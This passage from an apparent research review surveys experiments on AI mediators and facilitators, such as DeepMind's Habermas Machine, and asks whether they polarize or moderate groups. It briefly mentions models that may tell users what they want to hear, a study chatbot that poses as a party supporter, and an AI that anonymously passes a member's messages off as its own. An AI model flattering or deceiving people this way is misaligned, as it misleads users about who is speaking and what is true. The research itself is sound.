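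Luskin and colleagues think three features matter most: groups make no decision, participants are discouraged from taking public positions, and people are randomly sampled and then randomly assigned to groups. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely varied such features one at a time. The English groups polarized without a group decision, but having to make one could still increase polarization. An AI mediator that asks people to endorse a common statement brings back the group decision that Deliberative Polls leave out. The polls' results would therefore not be evidence that the mediator's groups will avoid polarizing, even with a balanced briefing and a random sample.

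## Experiments with AI that writes a group's common statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to write statements that a divided group can endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, some of whom only supplied training data. The researchers emphasize how much people liked the statements and how far groups came to agree. It is harder to tell whether the groups polarized, because the main measure of agreement can rise both when a group polarizes and when it moderates.

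### How the system chooses a statement

The participants never talk to each other. They work in groups of about five, and each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
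4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
6. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

A session covers three questions. Before and after it, participants rate their own positions on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

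The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the candidate statements in pairs. A statement that beats each of the others by majority vote wins. Suppose a group of five is deciding whether a chatbot should give medical advice. Statement A says yes, B says yes with warnings, and C says no. Three members rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A. A wins because it beats both other statements by three votes to two, even though two members rank it last and nobody ranks B last.

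Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that this rule lets a slight majority override a minority. They propose a standard, the proportional veto core, under which some of the members can block a statement if their share of the group plus the share of alternatives they all prefer to it exceeds 100 percent. In the example, two members are 40 percent of the group and prefer two-thirds of the statements to A, which adds up to 107 percent, so they can block A. The other three can block C in the same way, and nobody can block B.

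A different rule for choosing the statement might change little in practice, though. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues built a forerunner of the Habermas Machine that also drafted 16 candidates, but it predicted how strongly each member would agree with each one and chose the candidate with the highest average. When the researchers instead chose the candidate with the highest predicted agreement from its least satisfied member, neither the group's average agreement nor the least satisfied member's agreement reliably changed. They suggest that the candidates chosen by the average already took both sides into account.

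*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests a version of the Habermas Machine that uses Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Drafting up to 50 candidate statements instead of one did not clearly improve scores meant to reflect the least satisfied member. Tessler and colleagues, by contrast, found that the simulated election contributed more than any other component to people's endorsement of the statements. The results are hard to compare because language models scored the statements in the 2025 study, which had no human participants.

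The 2022 experiments also showed that the statements depended on what the members had written. When the system secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement with the statement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. On questions that divided a group, everyone supported a statement 41 percent of the time. But people were rating the wording of a statement, and someone can accept a compromise without changing their position.

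### Agreement before and after

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one person in each of 75 six-person groups to write statements. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, an average of 126 words to 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as better at capturing the majority's view, but its ratings of whether the statements included the minority's view did not differ significantly between the machine and the human mediators.

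The three main experiments had 1,692 participants in 349 groups. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement, the difference between the percentages of members on each side of a question. In a group of five, a 3–2 split scores 20, a 4–1 split scores 60 and unanimity scores 100. Group agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the increase is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent.

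Another 372 people read and rated each other's written opinions without seeing a group statement, and agreement within their groups did not change. The researchers call this an unmediated exchange of views, but the experiments did not compare the machine with people talking to each other.

Both persuasive arguments theory and social comparison theory predict that reading the others' opinions would move people, because the opinions contained arguments as well as positions. The lack of change among people who only read opinions suggests that the common statement, or the work of ranking and criticizing it, moved the other participants. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations, because the people who only read opinions wrote no critiques. A measure of group agreement also cannot detect people who stayed on the same side but became more certain.

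Any well-written common statement might lead to much the same convergence, whether an AI or a person writes it. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in discussions where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

### Toward the middle or toward the majority

The table shows how the same rise in group agreement can accompany either polarization or moderation. In this invented group, four people agree with a proposal and one disagrees. P is how far the average moves away from the midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1.

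| Members' ratings, from 1 to 7 | Group agreement | Mean | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 | 60 | 5.2 | |
| After, if the dissenter gives way: 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 100 | 5.8 | .10 |
| After, if everyone settles on "somewhat agree": 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 5.0 | −.03 |

Another analysis in the article helps tell these outcomes apart. Tessler and colleagues recoded each rating by how strongly it supported the side most of the group had initially favored. Support for that side rose after deliberation in all three experiments. In the first, the odds that a rating would reach any given level of support were about 1.7 times as high as before. For example, if half of the ratings had been "agree" or stronger before deliberation, about 63 percent would be afterward.

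This is group polarization, at least where the average leaned toward the side with more members, as it usually does. Careless answers cannot easily explain it, because they would tend to move groups toward the middle.

The result does not show which members changed their views. Lamm and colleagues thought that groups in many of the early experiments on attitudes polarized because outnumbered members gave way, and the same may have happened here. Depending on the experiment, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, but the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. The averages also can't show whether any group ended up with a more extreme view than any of its members started with.

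People seem to have adopted the group's wording more readily than they changed sides. In two-thirds of discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. They reported moving closer to the group in only 30 percent of discussions.

Group agreement is least useful for like-minded groups, where earlier research gives the most reason to expect polarization. About 23 percent of the discussions began without disagreement. If five people all move from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", P is .33, but group agreement stays at 100. Tessler and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate P for these groups.

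The machine also ran a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
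|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |

On the first three, an existing majority grew. On the last two, support started below half and ended above it, which a simple pull toward the majority wouldn't explain. But some people were neutral, so a position with 42 percent support may still have had more supporters than opponents. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The evidence for the shifts on the minimum wage, net zero and national pride was weaker than for the other two. No control group answered the questions twice without taking part, so news events might explain some of the changes.

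### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues also examined whether the statements favored the majority. They used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, then measured where it fell on a line between "No, I disagree" and "Yes, I agree". This put opinions and group statements on the same scale, so they could estimate how much weight a statement gave to each side. The measure is noisy, as the scores for people's written opinions correlated at .64 with the positions they had chosen on the seven-point scale.

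On average, people in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups, and their opinions had a weight of .29 in the initial statements. In the statements revised after the groups' critiques, this weight rose to .36, more than the minority's share. The researchers think the initial statements appealed to the majority, so the minority objected, and the revisions took these objections into account. Most participants preferred the revised statements. In a separate experiment, groups also preferred revisions that used their critiques to revisions that ignored them, so people did not simply like whichever statement came last.

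The revised statements could lean toward the minority while people moved toward the majority, because the two sides may not move equally toward a statement. Suppose the majority's average position is .75 and the minority's is .25. With 29 percent of members in the minority, the group's mean is .605. A statement that gives the minority a weight of .36 falls at .57, slightly closer to the middle. If everyone moved the same fraction of the way toward it, the group would moderate. But if the minority moves halfway, to .41, and the majority stays put, the mean rises to about .65. The group can therefore polarize even when the statement gives the minority more than its share of influence, and a developer who checked only the text would miss this.

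A statement can also include the minority's reasons but not its conclusion. In an example from Bakker and colleagues, three people considered whether to lower speed limits. One was clearly in favor, arguing that fast driving causes pollution and deaths. The system's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", then called for stricter enforcement near schools and for teaching people how speed affects pollution and fuel efficiency.

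Chooi and colleagues point out that the weights are averages, so they do not guarantee that the minority in a particular group will have any influence.

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether slanted statements caused the shifts. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not move significantly further toward it. In the citizens' assembly, groups that saw more statements agreeing with a proposal did not become significantly more favorable to it. The researchers take this as evidence that bias in the model did not drive the shifts. The evidence is weak, because both estimates were positive and uncertain, and a noisy measure of position would make any real effect look smaller.

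### Conditions the design removes and keeps

The machine removes several conditions that may cause polarization. People write their opinions, rankings and critiques in private, so they cannot compete to appear the most committed. Nobody can dominate by talking more. Members also don't repeat their arguments to each other, and Brauer and colleagues found that such repetition makes people more extreme.

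Some social comparison probably remains. Members can infer roughly where the group stands from a statement that begins "we believe," and those who disagree may realize they are outnumbered. Private reflection doesn't prevent convergence either. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected with an AI before a human discussion changed their opinions no more than others did, but the most extreme members of their groups ended up closer together.

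The design also keeps consensus as its goal. It applies a majoritarian voting rule to predicted rankings and then to the members' real rankings, both before and after the critiques. The developers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, so a candidate that described the disagreement accurately but pleased nobody would rarely win.

The argument pool usually contains only what the members wrote. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and that other systems would have to do so. Even the citizens' assembly left out the usual expert testimony. A mixed group can supply arguments on both sides, but in a like-minded group the machine would mostly collect arguments for one side. Showing them to everyone could polarize the group, as the complete summary did in the earlier example about medical advice.

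### Objections and the developers' reassessment

Many critics reject agreement as the goal. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the design overemphasizes agreement, keeps participation private and limits people to producing and evaluating opinions. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objects that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, but treated it as a precondition for the right kind of discussion. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues more broadly that democracy should manage conflicts between values openly and let the losing side keep its standing and try again.

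Several of the machine's developers responded to such concerns in a January 2026 reassessment published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that "common ground" can mean propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation without deeply believing them. A statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. This would be a good way to keep disagreement visible, but the experiments do not show that the machine reliably does it. Participants' own positions also changed, which suggests that the statements did more than record what people would accept for the sake of discussion.

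In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra questions whether people who never interact are deliberating at all. Sætra notes that Tessler and colleagues did not measure trust, respect or empathy between participants, so the machine might find a compromise in words while the underlying tensions remain. The Dallas Deliberative Poll did measure feelings toward the opposing party, which became warmer. The machine's developers accept that private mediation loses some benefits of meeting in person, but say nobody yet knows whether those benefits are essential for good proposals with lasting support. They add that most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and that people almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

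People may also trust the machine too much. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that people may consider the system objective because they misunderstand its designers' choices, such as how it ranks statements. If so, some people may have shifted because they learned where the group stood from a seemingly neutral source, rather than because the arguments were good. Researchers could test this by attributing the same statement to an AI for some people and to a human for others. The developers suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their rankings and letting them correct mistakes. This would make one design choice visible, but people could still mistake a majority's view for a neutral one.

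Spang and Coeckelbergh's letter *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes* raises the concern that equal votes may also be unfair when a decision affects some people much more than others. The Schulze method counts only the order of each person's preferences, not how much is at stake for them. If four people mildly prefer one rule about medical advice and a fifth depends on a chatbot for that advice, each person's ranking gets the same weight. The 2022 system's scores could reflect stronger preferences, but the developers warn that scores also reward people for exaggerating. They acknowledge that the newer system assumes people are honest too, and that some may learn to manipulate it after repeated use.

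A further suspicion is that the machine wins agreement by being vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this with the public data from the Habermas Machine experiments. They had language models play readers with different viewpoints and judge whether each group statement permitted various concrete cases. If x is the average judgment, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), the ambiguity score for a case is

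4x(1 − x)

The score is 0 when all readers agree on whether the statement permits or prohibits a case, and 1 when they are evenly split. If 90 percent think it permits the case, the score is .36.

Dong and colleagues examined groups that began with members on both sides. More ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or slightly favorable ones. The amount of disagreement hardly changed, so vagueness seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents. If this is right, the machine's popularity does not depend on using vague language to hide disagreement. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and the researchers did not check the ambiguity scores for these statements against human judgments. In a test on university speech policies, scores from simulated and human readers correlated moderately (.48).

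### Larger groups and newer systems

The machine's developers want to use it with far more than five people, but they warn that optimizing for endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements. They also note that people would struggle to check whether a statement fairly reflects 1,000 opinions.

The proposed solution is to work in stages. The machine could divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements from each set of ten tables, and finally combine the ten results into one. People could inspect the statements at each stage.

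Whether this would protect the minority depends on how the machine combines views. Suppose 60 percent of residents favor a proposal, the organizers assign tables at random, and the machine writes each statement to match the more common side, breaking ties at random. About 73 percent of the table statements would favor the proposal, then 94 percent of those at the next stage, and almost certainly the final one. If the machine instead gave both sides proportional weight in each statement, as it did on average in the initial statements for small groups, the 40 percent minority would keep its weight throughout.

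*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarize 1,000 American opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Every model's summaries represented people less well if they considered their opinion a minority view. Developers therefore cannot assume that a language model's summary will preserve minority views. The study did not use the Habermas Machine's simulated election or critique rounds, so its results do not show whether the machine has the same problem.

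The later studies test parts of the system or adapt it rather than repeating the British experiments in full. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 project that used AI to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who come from opposite sides of a severe conflict but already share an important aim. *Habermolt* (2026) uses AI delegates to deliberate on people's behalf because reading and writing take so much of participants' time.

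Newer models will not necessarily be better mediators either. The original system used a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. Tessler and colleagues found that it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model from 2024 that had instructions but no special training for the task. Today's models are far more capable, but a model that is better at writing statements people will endorse could increase polarization as well as agreement. To show which effect is stronger, an experiment could randomly assign both like-minded and mixed groups to the machine, to ordinary discussion or to no discussion, and report P for each.

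## Experiments with AI that takes part in the discussion

Some AI facilitators post messages while a group is talking, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never talked to each other. These facilitators can therefore change both the arguments people hear and the pressure they feel to agree. Few experiments with them measure whether groups polarize, and the most direct test is very small.

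### Common ground or missing viewpoints

*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI facilitators at Delft University of Technology. Groups discussed two Dutch climate policies: requiring homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient, and expanding offshore wind power in the North Sea. Both facilitators used the same language model and took evidence from the same documents for and against the policies.

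One facilitator summarized the discussion, pointed out common ground and remaining disagreements, and suggested a compromise. The other introduced viewpoints that the group had left out. To prepare it, the researchers sorted the answers of more than 12,000 people to a national climate survey into clusters, and a language model turned each cluster into a persona with typical attitudes, motives and arguments. During a discussion, this facilitator worked in four steps:

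1. It compared the conversation with the personas and chose one whose view was missing.
2. It played that persona to find points the persona would dispute.
3. It searched the documents for evidence on those points.
4. It showed the group a card describing the persona, then posted counterarguments from that point of view.

Sixteen master's students formed four groups of four. Each group had two 15-minute discussions on different policies, one with each facilitator. After every two and a half minutes of conversation, the chat froze for half a minute while the AI posted its message. The students reported their positions before and after each discussion.

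With the common-ground facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the missing-viewpoint facilitator, most groups moderated. Fewer people moved in the direction their group leaned and more stayed where they were, but no more people than before moved against it. Having fewer people move outward can reverse a group's result. For example, P is .025 if two of four members move outward by .1 and one moves inward by .1, but −.025 if the first two stay where they are.

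The students also rated how much each facilitator had helped to broaden the arguments and to ease social comparison. The missing-viewpoint facilitator averaged 5.17 for broadening the arguments and 4.50 for easing social comparison, compared with 3.98 and 3.86 for the common-ground one. Xia and colleagues conclude that the missing-viewpoint facilitator worked mainly through arguments, perhaps because a simulated persona lacks the social presence of a real group member. But these ratings are impressions, and the students could easily tell the two systems apart. Only the missing-viewpoint facilitator was designed to bring in new arguments, so its higher rating for broadening them is unsurprising.

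Four groups are too few to establish an effect. If each group were equally likely to polarize or moderate regardless of what the AI posted, the most likely result would be two groups polarizing, and at least three would moderate 31 percent of the time. The experiment also had no discussions without AI, so the groups that polarized with the common-ground facilitator might have done so anyway. Xia and colleagues add that differences in the groups' starting positions may have biased the comparison. They call their findings descriptive and say that larger samples and formal significance tests are needed.

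Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, had tried a similar idea in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the conversation and simulated absent people who had a stake in the decision. Participants and facilitators said the tool started new discussions, but they found some of its contributions too general. Building personas from real survey answers, as in Delft, may make the contributions more specific, but neither study tested this.

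### Like-minded groups that first talked to an AI

A much larger experiment measured polarization in groups whose members had each talked to an AI beforehand. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 Americans read a neutral introduction to one of three policies and rated their support for it. For the next seven minutes, some discussed their views with a chatbot that asked questions without taking a side. Others reflected in writing on similar questions, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three, without any AI.

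The researchers wanted every group to include both a supporter and an opponent, but on two of the policies they could not find enough people on one side, so 88 groups were one-sided. The table shows how much members' views moved toward or away from neutral during the discussion, with distance from neutral measured on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Before the discussion, members | One-sided groups | Two-sided groups |
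|---|---|---|
| Talked with the AI | +.24 | +.06 |
| Reflected in writing | +.35 | −.04 |
| Watched a video | +.36 | +.09 |

All three increases in one-sided groups were statistically significant, and none of the changes in two-sided groups was. The average increase in one-sided groups, .32, is equivalent to a P of about .05. That is close to the shift among the Colorado liberals, although the one-sided groups had only a short text chat and were not told to reach consensus.

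The researchers did not assign people at random to one-sided or two-sided groups, and most of the one-sided groups discussed public broadcasting. But one-sided groups became more extreme than two-sided ones even after the researchers adjusted for topic and members' starting views. Together with the English experiment on party supporters, this result is good evidence that like-minded groups still polarize when they talk online.

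It is much less clear whether the AI helped. One-sided groups moved .12 less after talking with the AI than after watching the video, but this difference was not significant (p = .30). The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −.35 to +.11, so the AI might have prevented nearly all of the polarization or made it slightly worse.

The chatbot did change when people reconsidered their views. Before the groups met, 30 percent of those who had talked with it changed their rating, compared with 17 percent of those who had watched the video. The video group caught up during the discussion. Writing alone made people's views slightly more extreme than watching the video did, but this difference disappeared after the discussion. A platform that asks people to write down their reasons in private might therefore polarize them a little before they read anyone else's.

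### How a chat differs from a group

Many more people discuss politics one-on-one with a chatbot than in a group with an AI facilitator. *DeliberationBench* (March 2026) reports an experiment on such chats with 4,088 Americans and six widely used models. Participants rated a set of policy proposals, talked with a model for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. A control group, made up of a quarter of the participants, talked about travel instead. All 65 proposals came from four earlier Deliberative Polls, so the researchers could compare the effects of the chats and the polls on the same questions. More than half were about chatbots, including one on whether a chatbot designed to tell jokes should be allowed to offend some people.

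Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction in the chats as in the polls. But on a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by .31 points in the polls and did not fall in the chats (+.03, p = .71). Average opinion can shift without changing the gap if both parties move the same distance in the same direction.

The standard deviation of views fell by .13 in the polls and rose by about .1 in the chats, though the difference between the chats and the control group was not significant (p = .07). The researchers had planned the analysis of this spread in advance, but not that of the partisan gap.

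A one-to-one chat has no group that could polarize. Users cannot compare their views with those of other participants, and nobody presses them to agree. Each user's questions also determine which arguments come up. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each ask a chatbot about giving every adult $1,000 a month, one of the 65 proposals. The Democrat asks how much it would reduce poverty, and the Republican asks what it would cost. Both may get accurate answers and end up with views that are further apart. In a mixed group, each would hear the answer to the other's question and have to respond to someone who disagrees.

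The researchers suggest that models may also tell users what they want to hear, but their analysis does not confirm this. The comparison cannot show that the lack of a group caused the difference, because the polls were much longer, used different participants, and provided briefings and experts. Testing the effect of the group would require randomly assigning people to a chat or a mixed-group discussion of the same length, with the same information.

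Some conversations with chatbots do reduce polarization. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk with a chatbot that claimed to support one party and took a position on an issue. They varied the party and the position independently. Partisan hostility and disagreement on the issue both fell when the chatbot defied expectations, either by sharing the person's party but disagreeing with them or by supporting the other party but agreeing with them. This fits self-categorization theory, since a dissenter in someone's own party changes their picture of what a typical member believes. A public body could hardly use the method as it stands, though, because its chatbot would have to claim to support a party.

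### Groups dividing money among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested live LLM facilitators on decisions about real charitable donations, with $7,200 at stake across the project. In each of three rounds, members of a three-person group privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations, so everyone had a reason to seek consensus.

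A first study, with 68 groups, compared AI facilitators running on three models. In a second study, each of 225 groups had one round with no facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarized, and one with an AI that intervened when it detected a problem such as hasty agreement or a silent member. The order of the rounds was random.

| Second study | No AI | Summarizing AI | Problem-spotting AI |
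|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion, 0 to 100 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Members' movement toward the group's average | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Members' total movement | 14.7 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| Human messages per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in members' number of messages | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, and the differences in how far individuals moved were small. Agreement had little room to increase, because more than half of the discussions without AI already ended in complete agreement. Participation did not become more equal. Participants still preferred having an AI facilitator and often praised it for including everyone, although in ratings right after each round they reported feeling no more heard with the AI than without it.

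The groups' agreements did change. Compared with rounds without AI, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. From transcripts, Parisi and colleagues infer that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals, and that this made the proposals seem more legitimate or gave the group a number to start from. They did not vary what the AI repeated to test this explanation.

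They describe their analysis of these shifts as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a shift. Both shifts had a p-value below .001, so they would remain significant after a correction for 18 comparisons. But the three members of a group influence each other, and a test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty of the result. A replication could focus on this one charity.

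This experiment did not test group polarization, because a division among three charities has no obvious neutral point. The agreement score measures homogenization, so a group would get the same score whether it settled on 30 percent for a charity or 24.5 percent. The distinction between homogenization and polarization matters more when one AI serves many groups. If groups drift in different directions by chance, their errors partly cancel out when an organizer combines the results, but a facilitator that pushes thousands of groups slightly in the same direction shifts the combined result by the same amount.

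### One junior among three seniors

The charity groups consisted of strangers with equal status. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied people who have something to lose by disagreeing. The study divided 96 Koreans into 24 groups of four and randomly assigned three members of each group to be seniors and one to be a junior. The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one, and the juniors believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay.

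Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature, so they could not tell which of the AI's messages came from the junior.

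| Juniors' average ratings, 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Counterarguments written by the AI made juniors feel less marginalized and more satisfied, apparently because juniors were no longer the only ones to disagree. The counterarguments did not make them feel safer. When the AI relayed the juniors' own views anonymously, all three ratings got worse, although Lee and colleagues had expected the anonymity to protect juniors. Juniors with this option wrote somewhat longer messages, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

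Interviews suggest why relaying failed. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did not hurt the junior when the AI had made up the argument, but when the argument was the junior's own, the junior felt dismissed and could not defend it without giving up anonymity. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the conversation might have moved on by then. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, a short position paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee (2026) argue that designers should consider both anonymity and whether people feel their contributions are their own.

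About 80 percent of decisions matched the seniors' preference, and neither version of the AI changed this pattern. Three of the four members favored the safe option and would usually have won a free vote, so the pattern alone does not prove that juniors gave in. But the experiment does show that a dissenter can feel better about a discussion without having more influence on its result.

The experiment is too small to settle how such systems affect juniors, since only 12 used each version. Lee and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many they would need. The participants were also playing roles, so the results may differ for people defending their own values or risking their jobs. Lee and colleagues think a relay might still be useful where open dissent could bring severe punishment, especially if users could edit the AI's wording and choose when to post it.

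### Effects on arguments and on social pressure

The evidence that AI facilitators can bring out more information is fairly strong. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), group members started with different facts, and those with an AI facilitator shared an average of 2.9 more facts than those without one. Human facilitators had no significant effect.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found that an AI facilitator can improve group decisions. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. Some groups had an AI that did not know the right answer but summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and challenged quick agreement. Of these groups, 57 percent unanimously chose the best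 candidate, compared with 33 percent of groups without AI. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI.

Better sharing helped these groups because facts that members held privately corrected their first impressions. In a like-minded group discussing values, better sharing could instead increase polarization, as in the earlier example about medical advice. A facilitator that draws out members' own arguments may therefore not have the same effect as one that brings in arguments the group is missing, as in Delft.

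There is less evidence that an AI can relieve social pressure. When the AI disagreed with the seniors, the Korean juniors felt less isolated but no safer. In the hiring experiment, groups with AI were more likely to vote unanimously, even though one of the AI's tasks was to play devil's advocate. The facts may simply have convinced everyone. On a question of values, the same increase could come from conformity, and a developer could not tell the difference without asking participants for their private views afterward.

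Social influence may also change when AI systems participate as equals. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) reports that a network of people and AI agents ended with less polarization and more agreement between neighbors than a network of only people. These results are preliminary, and the wording of the AI agents' instructions may also affect polarization.

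The reliability of these findings depends mainly on the number of groups, because members of a group influence each other and so are not separate tests. The 138 hiring groups are enough to show that AI can improve the sharing of facts, at least in tasks with a right answer. The results from the 225 charity groups make a large effect on agreement unlikely in short, friendly discussions. The 88 one-sided groups show that like-minded people polarize online, but they are too few to show whether talking with an AI beforehand helps. The Korean results on relayed messages justify caution, and the Delft results should be treated as a promising hypothesis.

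The results from the one-sided groups also allow a rough estimate of how many groups a proper test of the Delft facilitators would need. Suppose an AI halved the increase in extremity after the video, from .36 to .18. If views varied as much as they did in the experiment with one-sided groups, researchers would need roughly 100 like-minded groups in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. A test with one condition for each of the two facilitators and one without AI would need about 300 groups, compared with four in Delft.

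## Groups made up entirely of language models

Running 300 groups of language models costs far less than running 300 groups of people, and Leike proposed letting groups of models judge a chatbot's answers. Groups of models usually converge, and some also drift toward one kind of answer. In the experiment that most closely copied the early research on people, the groups of models did not polarize.

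### Drift and polarization

When people polarize, the direction depends on where their group started. A group of models can also move because its members share a tendency. If all the participants run on one model that favors refusing a request whatever persona it is given, the group may drift toward refusal even if it started out in favor of granting the request.

In a single group, drift and polarization can look identical. Researchers can separate them by running a second group whose starting views are the mirror image of the first group's. If a is the change in the mean of the group that starts above the midpoint, and b is the change in the mean of its mirror image, then

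drift = (a + b) / 2

polarization = (a − b) / 2

Suppose the first group moves from .65 to .75 and the second from .35 to .41. Drift is .08 and polarization is .02. A researcher who ran only the first group would find a P of .10 and might attribute all of it to polarization.

This test works only if researchers assign the starting views. Agents without personas start from the model's default opinion, so the group's initial leaning is the same as the model's bias.

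### Groups that converge

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had pairs of agents debate 362 topics from Change My View, a Reddit forum for contested opinions. Both agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. One played an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist, but neither persona came with a position on the topic. A neutral AI moderator supervised the debates. Nobody told the agents to agree, yet their final stances had an average similarity of .880 after three rounds and .892 after seven.

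This score is calculated by converting each agent's final stance into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. An average of .88 therefore does not mean that the agents agreed on 88 percent of the topics. Opposite stances might also score high if they share most of their words, as "chatbots should give medical advice" and "chatbots should not give medical advice" do. Two agents running on the same model may also have begun with similar stances. Better evidence of convergence is that the agents' arguments were most varied in the first round and became less varied afterward.

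Personas and moderators can change this pattern. In another 100 debates, Reza used a different model, gpt-oss-20B, and gave both agents a contrarian persona. Some pairs ended close together and others far apart when the moderator was neutral, but they agreed more when the moderator had a consensus-builder persona. An AI mediator's instructions could similarly determine how much agreement a simulated panel reaches.

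A similarity score cannot show which side a group has converged on. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 2,500 debates on five contentious topics. They gave some agents a centrist disposition and tracked which side these agents took. The centrists tended to join the side with more agents or the side with more intelligent ones.

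Centrists who join the majority can polarize a group. Suppose two agents start at .8, one at .2 and two centrists at .5, for a mean of .56. If both centrists move to .8, the mean rises to .68, a P of .12, even though the three agents who started on a side have not moved. The number of personas a developer starts on each side may therefore determine the outcome.

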